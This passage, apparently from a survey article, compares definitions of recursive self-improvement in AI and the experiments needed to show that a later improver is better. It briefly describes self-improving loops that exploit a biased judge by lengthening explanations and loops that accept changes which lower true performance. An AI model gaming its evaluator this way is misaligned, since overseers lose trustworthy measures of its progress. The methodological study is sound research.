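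Kwan and colleagues argue for these conditions in words, following earlier work on self-play, and don't derive a guarantee of improvement from them. Their experiments illustrate why the conditions matter. When they removed the checks that keep tasks tied to the article, the Challenger drifted towards generic tasks, and one model, Qwen3-8B, fell from an average of 37.7 across eight benchmarks to 37.4 after three rounds. With the checks, it reached 43.1. When they used a smaller model to write the rubrics, it often left out specific facts from the article, and the average was 2.8 points lower.

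But the conditions can't be sufficient, because neither formula includes the Solver, and a strong Solver may learn much less than a weak one from the same article. Kwan and colleagues ran a version that froze the Challenger after round one. With the same Challenger, Judge and articles, both information terms stay the same from then on, at least before the loop filters tasks by difficulty. Yet the Solver improved by only 0.8 points over the next two rounds, compared with 3.4 in the full loop. Its average rubric score on the training tasks rose to 0.71, so the tasks had become too easy for it.

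The formulas also don't distinguish useful information from useless information. A rubric that required an untraceable serial number from the article would satisfy the second condition, but the Solver could never learn to find the number. SCOPE isn't closed in the Shannon sense either, because it draws on Wikipedia in every round. The paper calls it "data-free" because it needs no human-written tasks.

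### How much can a loop change and still learn?

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, ask when a system that changes itself can still learn reliably from limited data. Their standard is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnability. A family of predictors meets it if some number of examples, the same for every possible source of data, is enough to find, with high probability, a predictor that performs nearly as well as the family's best.

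Whether such a number exists depends on the family's VC dimension, the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. For example, a classifier on a line might answer "plus" or "minus" according to the sign of a polynomial. With degree 1, its answer can change only once. It can label two points in all four ways, but it can't label three points plus, minus, plus, so its VC dimension is 2. Each extra degree raises the VC dimension by one. If a family can produce any labelling of any number of points, a perfect score on the examples doesn't guarantee a good score on new ones.

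A self-modifying system may start with a small family of predictors and expand it. Wang and colleagues therefore combine every family the system could reach under its own rule for accepting changes. They prove that PAC learnability is preserved exactly when this combined family has a finite VC dimension. Limiting each family separately isn't enough, because a family with one predictor has VC dimension zero, but infinitely many such families can together produce every labelling.

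The theorem assumes that the examples are independent draws from one unchanging source, and the analysis treats one kind of change at a time. The condition applies exactly to the polynomial classifier, where the loop meets it if it has to stop at degree 9 but fails if it can raise the degree without limit. The paper also applies the idea to a coding agent that adds tools and memory, but only as an interpretation. A system that fails the condition may still learn well in practice, because the guarantee has to cover even the worst possible source of data.

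Wang and colleagues also propose a rule for accepting changes, called Two-Gate. The new predictor has to come from a family, fixed in advance, whose VC dimension is at most $K$. Its error on $n$ validation examples also has to fall by at least $2\varepsilon + \tau$, where $\tau$ is a margin chosen in advance and $\varepsilon$ is the largest likely gap between measured and true error:

$$\varepsilon \approx \sqrt{\frac{K + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

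Here $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the validation error misleads by more than $\varepsilon$. Even if the old and new errors are each off by $\varepsilon$, the true error still falls by at least $\tau$. This guarantee is strong, but it requires many validation tasks. If we take the constant omitted from the formula to be 1, with $K = 10$, $\delta = 0.05$ and the bug fixer's 100 tasks, $\varepsilon$ is 36 percentage points, so the rule would reject the search tool that raised the score from 40 to 47. With 10,000 tasks, $\varepsilon$ is 3.6 points and the rule would still reject it.

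The guarantee also limits how long the loop can continue. If the true error starts at 60%, the best predictor in the family has an error of 10%, and the margin $\tau$ is 5 points, the loop can accept at most ten changes. To go further, it needs a smaller margin or a better family, and a larger family generally needs more data. A system that can weaken its own acceptance rule can also remove the guarantee, and Wang and colleagues don't claim to have fully solved that problem.

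### Can these conditions identify recursion?

These conditions concern whether learning can continue or remain reliable, and a loop can satisfy them without changing its improver. The refitting loop with six real samples per generation keeps its external signal and follows the same procedure in every generation. SCOPE with a frozen Challenger can satisfy both information conditions while a fixed training rule updates the Solver. Gradient descent on polynomials of degree 9 or less, with its fixed update rule, stays within Wang and colleagues' limit.

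A recursive loop can also fail these information conditions. Loop C, which works out each new factor from its own results, stores only two numbers, so its context doesn't grow as Ando's theorem requires. A prover that uses its own lemmas to find better search methods could be recursive without having any articles to hide from a Solver, so SCOPE's information terms wouldn't apply to it. A language model might improve its own training method for ten rounds on real data and then train only on its own outputs. It would then lose the external signal in Zenil's condition, but its first ten rounds would still have been recursive.

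Wang and colleagues' theorem shows the mismatch most clearly. If a system changes how it learns but keeps the same family of predictors, the VC dimension stays the same. The theorem's conclusion would therefore be the same even if the system replaced its whole learning procedure with a much better one that it discovered through its own work. Chen, Wang and Qu similarly conclude that "recursively self-improving" and "unboundedly self-improving" are different claims, because of a result in computability theory that a system's finite changes to itself can't take it beyond its existing class of computational power.

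An information limit can show that a loop will eventually run out of things to learn, but not whether the loop was recursive before then.

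## How can recursion be defined as a causal change in the improver?

Setting the error changes the next factor in loop C, but not in loops A and B. This doesn't show that loop C's new factor is better, because a loop's results could also change its improver for the worse. A causal definition of recursion has to require that the system's own work changes the improver and makes it better. Several definitions from 2026 require both, but they differ in how they measure the improvement and in which component they treat as the improver.

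### Making the next improvement with less work

Sunehag, who works at Google DeepMind, treats producing a better system as a task like any other and asks how much work it takes. In each round, a system in state $r_t$ produces a successor in state $r_{t+1}$. He says the round shows "positive recursive gain" if it meets two conditions, which we can call self-contribution and efficiency.

Self-contribution means that something in $r_t$ helped to make $r_{t+1}$. To test this, we replace one part of $r_t$ with a valid alternative, keep everything else the same, and run the round again. The part contributed if the replacement changes the round's output, the work it takes, what it writes to its stored state, or whether it finishes. A difference doesn't count if it appears only in a part that the round copies unchanged into the successor.

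Efficiency means that the successor is better at making a further improvement. One way to satisfy this condition is to need less work for a comparable improvement:

$$w_{r_{t+1}}(q,\lambda) < w_{r_t}(q,\lambda)$$

Here $w$ is the least work a state needs to achieve an improvement of size $q$, if it receives at most $\lambda$ symbols of instructions from outside. Both states have the same limit $\lambda$, so nobody can help the successor by giving it longer instructions. The other way is to achieve a larger improvement than the producer can, with the same limits on work and instructions. Sunehag calls a chain of such rounds "recursive improvement" if the evaluator, the system boundary and the rule for counting work stay the same throughout.

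He measures each improvement relative to the system that made it. A fixed program outside the loop records the actual producer next to the proposed successor, so the loop can't inflate its measured improvement by choosing a weak baseline. An absolute target would be misleading. Loop A, which always multiplies its error by 0.9, needs seven steps to bring its error from 1 to below 0.5, but only six if it has already completed a round. It would seem to have become better at improving, when it had only started closer to the target. If the target is a 30% cut in its current error, loop A needs four steps every time.

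Loop C needs three steps for the same 30% cut at the start, two after one round and one after two rounds. The number of steps can't go any lower, which illustrates a limit that Sunehag points out. If every reduction saves at least one step and every successful run takes at least one step, a system that starts at $w_0$ steps can have at most $w_0 - 1$ successive reductions for the same $q$ and $\lambda$. The recursion can continue after that, but later gains have to come from larger improvements. With a budget of one step, loop C cuts its error by 10% at first, then by 19%, 34% and 57%.

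"Comparable" can be defined in different ways, and the definition affects the result. If the target is to remove a fixed 0.25 of error instead of 30% of the remaining error, loop A needs three steps at the start and four after one round, so it seems to get worse at improving. Sunehag leaves the definition to the evaluator and requires only that it stay the same. For the bug fixer, the evaluator would have to decide in advance whether going from 40 fixes to 50 is comparable to going from 90 to 100.

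His worked example is the search of a 16-word catalogue described earlier. A round succeeds if it makes two more words findable within 37 instructions. Splitting a group of $m$ entries takes $8m + 9$ instructions. Round one splits groups of 16, 8, 4 and 2, which takes 276 instructions. Round two starts from a group of eight that round one set aside, so it only splits groups of 8, 4 and 2, which takes 139. The difference of 137 is the number of instructions needed to split all 16 entries, which is why undoing that split removes the entire reduction.

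Each round also has 459 instructions of overhead, mostly for writing out the producer and the successor. Over four rounds, the splitting falls from 276 instructions per round to 25, but the total per round falls by only about a third, from 735 to 484. The apparent size of a recursive gain can therefore depend heavily on what we count as work.

For language models, whose results vary from run to run, Sunehag compares the budgets needed to reach the same probability of success. Suppose each proposal from the bug fixer's old improver has a 10% chance of producing a real five-point gain, and each one from its new improver has a 40% chance. If proposals are independent and the evaluator makes no mistakes, the old improver needs 22 proposals for a 90% chance of success, and the new one needs 5.

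The self-contribution condition is easy to satisfy, so even loop B, which follows a timetable, can show positive recursive gain although its results never affect its factors. If the timetable is inside the system boundary, loop B needs three steps for a 30% cut at the start and two after one round, the same as loop C. Its starting state also contributed to its successor, because a different starting error would have led to a different error after the round. If the timetable is outside the boundary, both states receive the same factors and the gain disappears.

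To trace the successor's advantage to a particular product of the round, Sunehag also proposes replacing only that product in the successor. Restoring loop B's old error does not change the number of steps it needs next, but setting its round counter back does, so the whole advantage comes from the counter having reached two. Few people would call this self-improvement. It seems better to require that the improver's change depend on what the round achieved, which can be tested by resetting the error.

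### Does the improved improver improve itself?

*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* divides the improvement process into two layers. In the lower layer, a learning procedure trains the robot by choosing practice data, evaluating attempts and updating the robot's controller. In the upper layer, a person, a fixed rule, a search process or a learned program revises the learning procedure. The paper uses "improver" only for the upper layer.

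When a robot keeps missing the same grasp, adding a corrected grasp to its training data is a repair. The rule for choosing which failed grasps to correct is part of the learning procedure, and whoever changes that rule is the improver.

Let $I^K(F)$ be the learning procedure that improver $I$ writes in response to a set of new failures $F$, using knowledge $K$. Let $J$ be the success rate of a robot trained with that procedure, always from the same starting robot and with the same resources. $K_0$ is what the improver knew before some earlier repairs, and $K_1$ is what it knew afterwards. The first link, R1, is

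$$J(I^{K_1}(F)) > J(I^{K_0}(F))$$

This says that what the improver learned from earlier repairs helps it to write better learning procedures. The second link, R2, is about whether this knowledge also helps the improver to revise itself. Call the improver after the repairs $A$. Let $A_1$ be what it becomes when it revises itself with the acquired knowledge $K_1$ and a record $H$ of further repairs, and let $A_0$ be what it becomes with the same record but only the older knowledge $K_0$. Then R2 requires

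$$J(A_1(F)) > J(A(F)) \qquad \text{and} \qquad J(A_1(F)) > J(A_0(F))$$

In an invented example, robots succeed at 60% of grasps using a procedure the improver produced before the repairs and at 68% using one it produced after them, so R1 holds. The improver then revises itself using what it has learned, and its next procedure gives 73%. R2 requires this to exceed both the 68% from the unrevised improver and the success rate from the same improver revised without the acquired knowledge. R2 holds if the rate without that knowledge is 70%, but fails if it is also 73%, because the knowledge did not improve the revision.

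These links treat loop B more sensibly than Sunehag's conditions do. According to the paper, new improver code in every round isn't enough for R1 or R2 when a designer writes it, or when a search finds it without using what previous repairs taught. An improver that trains on its own repair history can satisfy R1 even if the training recipe never changes, which fits the earlier reply to the objection that every loop follows some fixed rule. The links also use identical starting robots, whereas Sunehag compares whole systems. His successor might therefore need less work only because its solver has become easier to improve.

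However, R2 may be too strict because it requires both revisions to use the same record $H$. An improver that had learned to choose more informative repairs would get no credit for the better record it could have collected. In loop C, for example, an improved factor produces a larger cut in the error, which the loop uses to compute an even better factor. But two copies of loop C given the same factor and the same record of cuts compute the same next factor, so under a literal reading, loop C satisfies R1 but not R2. Letting each improver collect its own record with the same budget would avoid this problem.

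### Four levels of evidence

Han, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, also study robots but place the threshold for recursion lower. They write $x_t$ for the solver, $\varphi_t$ for the improver and $D_t$ for the experience available in round $t$:

$$x_{t+1} = U_{\varphi_t}(x_t, D_t) \qquad\qquad \varphi_{t+1} = R(\varphi_t, x_t, D_t)$$

The left equation updates the solver and the right one updates the improver. Recursion occurs when the new $\varphi$ from the right equation goes back into the left one and controls a later update. The paper sorts claims into four levels, shown here with the grasping robot.

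| Level | Claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Adaptation within one task | The robot adjusts its grip during an attempt, and the adjustment disappears when it starts again |
| L1 | Lasting gain in capability | The robot learns from failed grasps and succeeds more often later |
| L2 | Inherited change to the improvement process | The system notices that it has few examples of slipping, changes how it selects practice data, and uses the new method in later training |
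| L3 | Verified improver gain | From the same starting robot and with the same resources, the new method leads to larger gains than the old one on independent tests |

Han and colleagues call the change at L2 "mechanistic recursion" and say it can be effective or ineffective. Only L3 requires the change to help.

The same component can belong to the solver or the improver, depending on its use. A robot's model of its surroundings is part of the solver when the robot uses it to plan movements, and part of the improver when the model generates practice data. The level therefore depends on how later training uses a change, not on whether the change is in weights, memory or code.

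An experiment can reach L3, the top of this scale, without satisfying R1 or R2. Suppose a program writes new reward code, which scores the robot's attempts during training, and the new code trains identical robots better than the old code did. Han and colleagues count this as recursion within a component of the improver, even if the program that writes the code never changes. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* classifies it as "procedure improvement", which comes before both links. The two definitions differ in how many layers up the change must reach to count as recursion.

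The lower threshold seems closer to the usual meaning of recursive self-improvement, since the system's earlier change makes it better at making later changes. But somebody could describe the unchanging program as a fixed optimiser whose product includes reward code. R1 and R2 rule out that description, so a study that satisfies them supports a stronger claim.

### An improver that changes without getting better

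The rival criteria are easiest to compare on a single case. Suppose the bug fixer's improver may rewrite its own instructions. In round one, it reads the transcripts of failed attempts by date. It finds that its best ideas came from long transcripts, so it writes an instruction to read the longest first, which it follows in the next round. We then give the old and new improvers identical copies of the agent and the same budget. Each adds five fixes on average (this number is also invented), so the new reading order is no better than the old one.

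| Criterion | Is this loop recursive? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Editability | Yes | The loop rewrites its improver |
| Self-reference | Yes | The improver reads and changes its own instructions |
| L0–L3 scale | At L2, but not at L3 | Later rounds use the new instructions, but they don't help |
| Recursive gain | No | The next improvement takes as much work as before |
| R1 and R2 | No | What the improver learned doesn't lead to better results |
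| Compounding | No | There are no improver gains that could grow |

This case would also pass a test that checked only whether round one influences the improver, because different results in round one would have led to different instructions.

### Is permission to rewrite the improver enough?

Niu and colleagues describe recursive self-improvement as making the process that produces later updates "writable". Gong and colleagues' "recursive development" is similar. We can often check whether a loop meets such a criterion by reading the code, without running an expensive experiment. The criterion is also useful for safety research, which is Gong and colleagues' concern, because it counts changes that make an improver worse or more reckless, and these can matter as much for safety as changes that make it better.

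Editability is too weak to define self-improvement, though. STOP, a system that rewrites its own orchestration code, runs an improver that optimises other programs and then gives the improver its own code to optimise. *Dalek* (2026), a paper on the design of agent systems, reports that mean performance rose over the iterations when STOP used GPT-4 and fell when it used weaker models. The improver was equally editable in both cases, so a definition based on editability alone would count the loop that got worse as recursive self-improvement.

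Some researchers use the name even more loosely. In *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), an AI author writes successive versions of a software package for robots and other embodied agents, using each version and the evidence from running it to write the next. The paper calls this recursion "over the artifact, not over the author", because the author's weights, instructions, tools and method of diagnosis stay the same. By a causal definition, this is iterated optimisation, like loop A. The paper acknowledges this and leaves improvement of the improver to future work.

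### Does a recursive system have to represent itself?

Zhang and colleagues propose that a self-improving system needs "introspection", the ability to simulate and evaluate its own operation. In computability theory, Kleene's second recursion theorem shows that programs can be written to obtain their own source code and compute with it. Zhang and colleagues use this result to construct a program that simulates its own code inside a virtual machine. They argue that complete self-modification requires an adequate description of the system's relevant structure, though not necessarily a copy of every weight.

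Zhang and colleagues present introspection as a candidate necessary condition for complete autonomous self-improvement in their formal setting, not as a definition of recursion. It wouldn't work well as a definition, because a program that prints its own source code has a complete description of itself and improves nothing, while loop C gets better at improving without any description of its own code. They also prove that no general procedure can decide whether a modification is an improvement, so even a system with perfect access to itself can't always tell whether a rewrite will help.

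The "self" in self-improvement can also have a weaker meaning. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses it in a "purely structural" sense, meaning only that the improvement process refers back to itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that the process can involve many AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computers, and need not be one AI rewriting itself.

Two coding agents that edit only each other's harnesses can become better at improving the pair, because each can make the other a better editor. A causal definition can count this as recursive if the improver includes both agents. But if the improver includes a whole laboratory, the researchers' growing skill becomes part of it too. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* says that an outside designer's growing expertise doesn't make a system recursive, so a claim about an AI system needs a narrower boundary that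 excludes the researchers.

### Do the gains have to grow?

Chen and colleagues separate the claim that a later improver is better from the claim that improver gains grow over time, which they call compounding. The catalogue search saved 137, then 73, then 41 instructions, so it shows recursive gain without compounding, and a definition of recursion that required compounding would exclude it.

Whether gains grow can also depend on the scale used to measure them. Successive rounds of loop C do the work of one, two, four and eight of loop A's steps, and this number keeps doubling. If we instead measure the percentage of the remaining error that each round removes, it rises from 10% to 19%, 34%, 57% and 81%. These increases grow from 9 points to about 25, but the next two are only 15 and 3 points because no round can remove more than 100% of the error. Since loop C keeps compounding on the first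 scale but eventually stops on the second, compounding is a poor test of whether a loop is recursive.

### What if a backup would have made the same change?

Causal definitions have a problem when something else would have made the same change. Suppose round one writes a search tool that makes the improver better. An engineer has stored an identical tool, with a script that installs it if the improver has no search tool at the end of the round. If we remove the tool that round one wrote, the script installs the copy, and the improver ends up the same. By a simple intervention test, round one had no effect on the improver, even though the improver is using the tool that round one wrote.

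Philosophers call this preemption. In the usual example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock shatters it a moment before Billy's would have. Suzy's throw caused the bottle to break, even though it would have broken without her throw.

In *Causes and Explanations*, Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl (2005) define actual causation, meaning what caused a particular event, in a way designed to handle such cases. In Halpern's 2015 version, we may hold other facts as they actually were while we change the suspected cause. Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle stays whole, so her throw was a cause.

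To apply this to the loop, let $S = 1$ if round one writes the tool, $B = 1$ if the engineer has stored a copy, $R = 1$ if the script installs the copy, and $T = 1$ if the improver ends up with the tool:

$$R = B \text{ and not } S \qquad\qquad T = S \text{ or } R$$

In the actual run, $S = 1$, $B = 1$, $R = 0$ and $T = 1$. Setting $S$ to 0 makes $R$ equal 1, so $T$ stays at 1. But if we set $S$ to 0 and hold $R$ at its actual value of 0, $T$ becomes 0. Round one was therefore an actual cause of the improver having the tool. The stored copy was not an actual cause, because removing it leaves $T$ at 1 whichever other variables we hold at their actual values.

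James Woodward (2003), in *Making Things Happen*, reaches the same conclusion by examining one causal route at a time. We change the start of the route, here round one, and hold the direct causes of $T$ that are off the route at their actual values.

This reply works only if we know whether the script ran. If our model contains only $S$, $B$ and $T$, with $T = S$ or $B$, then the loop's tool and the engineer's copy play identical roles, so we can't tell which one the improver is using. A log of a self-improvement run therefore needs to include the origin of each retained change. Gong and colleagues similarly point out that finding the same safety failure in several descendants of a system doesn't show that they inherited it. Identifying how the failure reached them requires both a record of origins and separate tests of the descendants.

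Sunehag's self-contribution test partly handles the problem because it compares the work and the sequence of writes as well as the final output. Installing a stored file usually involves different writes from building a tool, so the test detects a difference even if both runs end with the same improver. He also requires evidence of how a product arose and persisted before crediting it with the successor's advantage.

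The size of that credit can still be misleading. Suppose the catalogue search could restore its first split from a spare copy in 20 instructions. Undoing the split would then add 20 instructions to the next round instead of 137, and the split would seem almost useless. Sunehag notes that replacing one component measures its saving given the others, while replacing all of them measures their combined saving, and that such savings don't always add up. R1 has the same weakness, because if an improver's notes only repeat what its weights store, removing the notes may make no difference even though the improver learned something from its earlier repairs.

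Sometimes neither source comes first, as when two copies of the agent write the same tool in the same round and either would have been enough. Halpern's 2015 definition treats the two together as the cause and each as part of it, while the 2005 definition counts each as a cause. This makes little difference for recursion if both copies belong to the loop, since we can remove both and see whether the improver gets worse. If an engineer supplied one of the tools, we should credit the loop with only part of the improvement.

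Actual causation identifies where the better improver came from, but not how much the loop's work changed the outcome. With the engineer's script in place, the loop produced its own better improver, but the improver would have been just as good if it hadn't. The improver's origin is the relevant fact for deciding whether this run was recursive, but what would have happened without the loop's work matters more for predicting how much recursion speeds up progress. If engineers would have installed the same tool a day later, the loop's recursion saved one day.

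## What comparison shows that a later improver is better?

To show that a later improver is better, we have to compare it with an earlier one on the same job. An ordinary run gives them different jobs. The bug fixer's round-one improver works on an agent that fixes 40 bugs, while its round-ten improver works on an agent that already fixes, say, 70. If the later improver adds fewer fixes, it may be worse, or it may be better but have harder bugs left to work on.

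### The diagonal problem

Chen and colleagues write $g(s, I)$ for the average gain, measured outside the loop, when improver $I$ works on solver state $s$ with a fixed budget. These values form a grid with a row for each solver state and a column for each improver. A run pairs each solver state only with the improver from the same step, so it fills in only the diagonal.

Their example has two solver states, A and B, which both score zero. Any improver gains 0.1 from A and 0.8 from B. Suppose a run applies its earlier improver to A and its later improver to B.

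| | Earlier improver | Later improver |
|---|---|---|
| State A | 0.1 | not observed |
| State B | not observed | 0.8 |

The log shows 0.1 for the earlier improver on state A and 0.8 for the later improver on state B, so the later improver seems better by 0.7. In fact the two are equally good, and either would get 0.1 on A and 0.8 on B. But the log would look the same if the state made no difference and the later improver were better by 0.7. The later improver would then get 0.8 on A, and the earlier one would get 0.1 on B. Comparing states with equal scores doesn't help, since A and B both score zero, and states with the same score can differ in how easy they are to improve. An agent with a wrong file path in its settings and an agent that can't program can both fail every test, but the wrong path takes one line to repair.

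If the solver state determines the improver, more runs of the same kind can't show whether a later improver is better. Chen and colleagues prove this by constructing a second explanation that fits the data equally well. Let $\phi(s)$ be the improver that comes with state $s$, where the state includes everything in the run's history that affects the improver. Let $K(\cdot \mid s, I)$ be the probabilities of each possible gain and next state when improver $I$ works on $s$.

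A run starts in some state $s_0$, which comes with improver $\phi(s_0)$, so the outcome of the round follows $K(\cdot \mid s_0, \phi(s_0))$. The next state comes with its own improver, and so on. Now imagine a world with these probabilities instead:

$$\tilde{K}(\cdot \mid s, I) = K(\cdot \mid s, \phi(s)) \quad \text{for every } I$$

The choice of improver has no effect in this world, because every improver gets the results that $\phi(s)$ would have got. But $K$ and $\tilde{K}$ agree on every pair that a run can visit, so each possible log has the same probability under both, however many runs we collect and wherever they start. The logs are therefore consistent with no difference between two improvers, whatever the true difference is.

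Loop C has this problem even if a coin toss sets its first factor. An error of 0.9 after round one always comes with a factor of 0.81 and then falls to 0.729, so we can't rule out from the log that it would fall to 0.729 whatever the factor was. To rule this out, we would have to start from the same error and try a different factor, such as 0.9, which would give 0.81.

The proof doesn't apply if the same solver state sometimes gets different improvers by chance, because the logs then contain some of the missing comparisons. We can also work out the missing comparisons if we know enough about how the loop works. For example, we know that loop C multiplies its error by its factor, so we can recover the factor by dividing each error by the one before. Nobody knows a comparable law for coding agents.

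### Running a swap test

The most direct remedy is to try improvers on solver states that they didn't arise with. For the bug fixer, a swap test would go like this:

1. Save the improvers from rounds one and ten, and declare which files belong to the improver. Han and colleagues say that the code for making updates, and any memory about how to improve, should move with the improver. The solver's own skills and memories stay with the starting agent.
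2. Make two identical copies of one starting agent. If the later improver brings parts of the later solver with it, the starting points are no longer the same.
3. Give one copy to each improver, with the same budget, and don't let either improver change during the test.
4. Score the two resulting agents on bugs that nobody has used to propose changes or to choose between versions.
5. Repeat all this with fresh copies, and report the average difference and its uncertainty.

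We can repeat this with another starting agent. In this invented example, the agent from round one initially fixes 40 of 100 unused bugs, and the agent from round ten fixes 70. The table gives the average number of fixes each improver adds.

| | Round-one improver | Round-ten improver |
|---|---|---|
| Round-one agent (40 fixes) | +7 | +11 |
| Round-ten agent (70 fixes) | +2 | +4 |

The original run would show only the +7 and the +4, so the improver would seem to have become worse. But the round-ten improver adds four more fixes than the round-one improver when both start from the earlier agent, and two more when both start from the later agent. Both improvers add fewer fixes when they start from the later agent, which shows that the later agent is harder to improve.

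Han and colleagues define the quantity to estimate as the difference between the two improvers' gains. With $J(s)$ for the score of state $s$ on the unused tasks and $I(s)$ for the agent that improver $I$ produces from it,

$$\Delta G = E\big[\,(J(I'(s)) - J(s)) - (J(I(s)) - J(s))\,\big]$$

The starting score cancels out, so $\Delta G$ can be positive even if both improvers make the agent worse. If the old improver takes the agent from 40 fixes to 30 and the new one takes it from 40 to 36, $\Delta G$ is +6. Han and colleagues therefore also require the new improver to raise the agent's score.

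Budgets are hard to match because two improvers that each make ten proposals may use very different amounts of computing time. *Infinity Machine* (2026), a paper on a self-improving research agent, reports that the agent scored 0.944 on the tasks available during development with some extra written lessons and 0.927 without them. The lessons had made the agent run more experiments, at twice the cost, and both versions scored 1.000 on held-out tasks. Han and colleagues recommend separate limits for training computation, verification, human time and, for robots, hours of operation and resets, because we can't convert one into another at a fixed rate.

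The experimenter also has to choose in advance between an equal-budget and an equal-gain comparison, because one improver can be ahead after ten proposals and behind after a hundred. If the earlier improver can't reach the target gain at any budget, the reduction in budget can't be calculated. Sunehag treats this case separately, as an extension of what the system can attain.

Scoring on unused tasks matters because both improvers choose among noisy results during the test, and a result can look good by chance. In an experiment in *RSIGym* (2026), an AI agent compared candidate systems on six tasks and selected one that scored better than the starting system. On the full set of 37 tasks, the selected system's official score was 0.004 lower than the starting system's.

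The rule for accepting changes has to be the same for both improvers, unless it counts as part of the improver. When Gao and colleagues let a loop accept any change that raised the validation score, its true performance fell by up to 4.96 points from an earlier peak, averaged over their settings. With their stricter rule, the figure was 0.05 points.

The two improvers can work from the same data or collect their own. For the bug fixer, we could give both improvers the same transcripts of failed attempts, or let each choose which bugs to run the agent on. Sharing transcripts leaves out whether an improver has learned which failures are worth studying. If each improver collects its own, we measure its choice and use of data together. Han and colleagues recommend both tests but warn that the difference between the two tests' results doesn't simply equal the value of better data, because how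 an improver uses data also affects what it collects next.

### What do other comparisons estimate?

A frozen-improver comparison runs the whole loop twice from the same start, once with an improver that may change and once with one that may not. In an exploratory experiment in *SelfImprove-Bench* (2026), a system called HyperDSH revised an existing agent harness for a group of tasks called Combat. The original harness scored 0.751 on held-out tasks. The revised harness scored 1.207 when the improver stayed fixed and 1.326 when it could change. The fixed improver achieved about four-fifths of the total gain, and letting the improver change added 0.119. We would need to know how much repeated runs vary to tell whether that difference is more than luck.

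This design measures what we gain by letting the improver change during a run. It doesn't directly compare an earlier improver with a later one, because the two runs soon have different solvers. Suppose the bug fixer starts with an improver that edits tools, then replaces it with one that edits instructions. Each improver adds seven fixes in its first round but only one in its second, because few easy edits of its kind remain. Over two rounds, a run that keeps the tool editor gains eight fixes and a run that switches gains fourteen, so the frozen-improver comparison shows a six-fix advantage from changing the improver.

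In a swap test starting from the original agent, either improver would add seven fixes. The instruction editor would add six more fixes than the tool editor if the agent's tools were already better, and six fewer if its instructions were already better. All these results are correct, so the claim that "the later improver is better" is incomplete unless it specifies the starting agent.

Chen and colleagues ask researchers to say whether they mean the difference between improvers at one solver state or the average difference over a declared set of states. For a self-improvement loop, it seems sensible to include an early agent, a late agent and an agent from outside the run that neither improver has worked on. Testing on the late agent shows whether the new improver helps where the loop will use it next. An improver that helps only the solver it developed with can still be useful, but that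 is a narrower finding than showing that the improver is better in general.

A frozen-knowledge control, which R1 uses, removes what the later improver learned from earlier repairs. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* contrasts this with freezing the whole improver, which can show that changing the improver helped but not which acquired knowledge was responsible. Suppose the bug fixer's improver has kept notes over ten rounds, and an engineer has also given it a newer language model. In the swap test, this later improver added eleven fixes to the early agent, compared with seven for the original improver. If the later improver adds ten without its notes, the notes contribute only one of the four extra fixes, at least when it uses the newer model. Han and colleagues also require version records showing that the system itself produced and used the revised improver, because an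 improver supplied by an engineer could win the same swap test.

Randomised pairing is useful if we have many starting agents. We could save twenty agents from different runs and toss a coin for each to decide which improver works on it. The solver state then doesn't affect which improver an agent gets, and the difference between the two groups estimates the average improver gain over the twenty agents. If we have enough compute to give a copy of every agent to each improver, the estimate will usually be more precise, because differences between the agents cancel out.

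The last comparison is between the later improver and the original with extra search. Changing an improver uses resources that the original could have spent on more proposals. Chen and colleagues suggest giving the original the same total resources, or using them to sample many candidates and keep the best. A later improver can win a swap test and still save fewer resources than it took to produce. If rewriting the improver takes the same resources as 100 proposals, and the new version needs ten fewer proposals for each improvement, it takes ten improvements to recover those resources.

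### When the solver is also the improver

If one set of weights is both solver and improver, a swap test has to use whole models, with an older and a newer version each improving a copy of the older one. But the newer version is also a better solver, so it could write correct answers for the copy to train on.

Suppose the older and newer models each try to improve a copy of the older model, which starts at 40 fixes. The older model raises its copy to 45, and the newer model raises its copy to 60 by writing out solutions. The newer model therefore has an advantage of 15 fixes on the swap test. It is better at teaching the older model, but it may be no better at improving itself, because it can't teach itself answers it already knows.

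A useful check is to have both models improve copies of the newer one. If the newer model's advantage over the older one disappears, it was probably passing on its own problem-solving abilities. We could also restrict the improvers to changes that can't contain solutions, such as training settings, although this would exclude some legitimate improvements.

A frozen-knowledge control is difficult here too, because removing one lesson from an improver's weights is harder than removing a file of notes. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* says that such cases need their own control. One option is to train another copy without the repair history, but the two copies may also differ by chance.

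### How many runs are enough?

With only a few runs, we can easily fail to detect that a later improver is better. Suppose the round-ten improver adds an average of four more fixes than the round-one improver, and each improver's gains have a standard deviation of five fixes between runs. With three runs of each, a standard test at the 5% level would detect the difference only about 12% of the time. We would need 26 runs of each for an 80% chance. A small experiment that finds no clear difference is therefore weak evidence that the improvers are equally good.

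Three agents tested on 100 bugs each give 300 results, but they come from only three runs of the improver. Testing on more bugs would measure those three agents more precisely, but it wouldn't show how much a fourth agent would differ. Han and colleagues therefore recommend calculating uncertainty from the units the experimenter assigned, and warn against treating attempts that share a task, robot or random seed as independent.

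Pairing can reduce the number of runs. If both runs in a pair start from the same agent and use the same tasks, and the gains within a pair have a correlation of 0.75, about nine pairs would be enough instead of 26 runs of each improver. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) uses pairing to compare solvers. Its agent edits its own weights, then runs the edited and previous versions on the same tasks with the same seeds and receives the difference in performance with its standard error.

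When left to itself, that agent tests on only a few tasks and mistakes chance for a real effect. The loop therefore measures the size of a test in steps, so the agent can try the first few steps of many tasks with the same number of steps as a few full attempts. Such short tests could miss effects that appear only later in a task. Saving steps is harder when testing an improver, because each pair also needs two complete attempts to produce a better agent.

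### An evaluator with the loop's own errors

Unused tasks protect against lucky scores, but not against an evaluator that makes the same mistakes on every task. Suppose a language model judges the bug fixes and scores them higher when they come with long, confident explanations. The loop will tend to keep changes that make the explanations longer. If the same model grades the final test, the agent will score higher on new bugs too, even if its fixes are no better.

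Chen and colleagues write $b(s)$ for the systematic error that the loop's own evaluator makes in favour of system $s$, and $\lambda$ for how strongly the final evaluator shares that error. If the final evaluator's other errors average zero,

$$E[\text{measured gain}] = E[\text{true gain}] + \lambda\, E[\,b(s_{\text{final}}) - b(s_0)\,]$$

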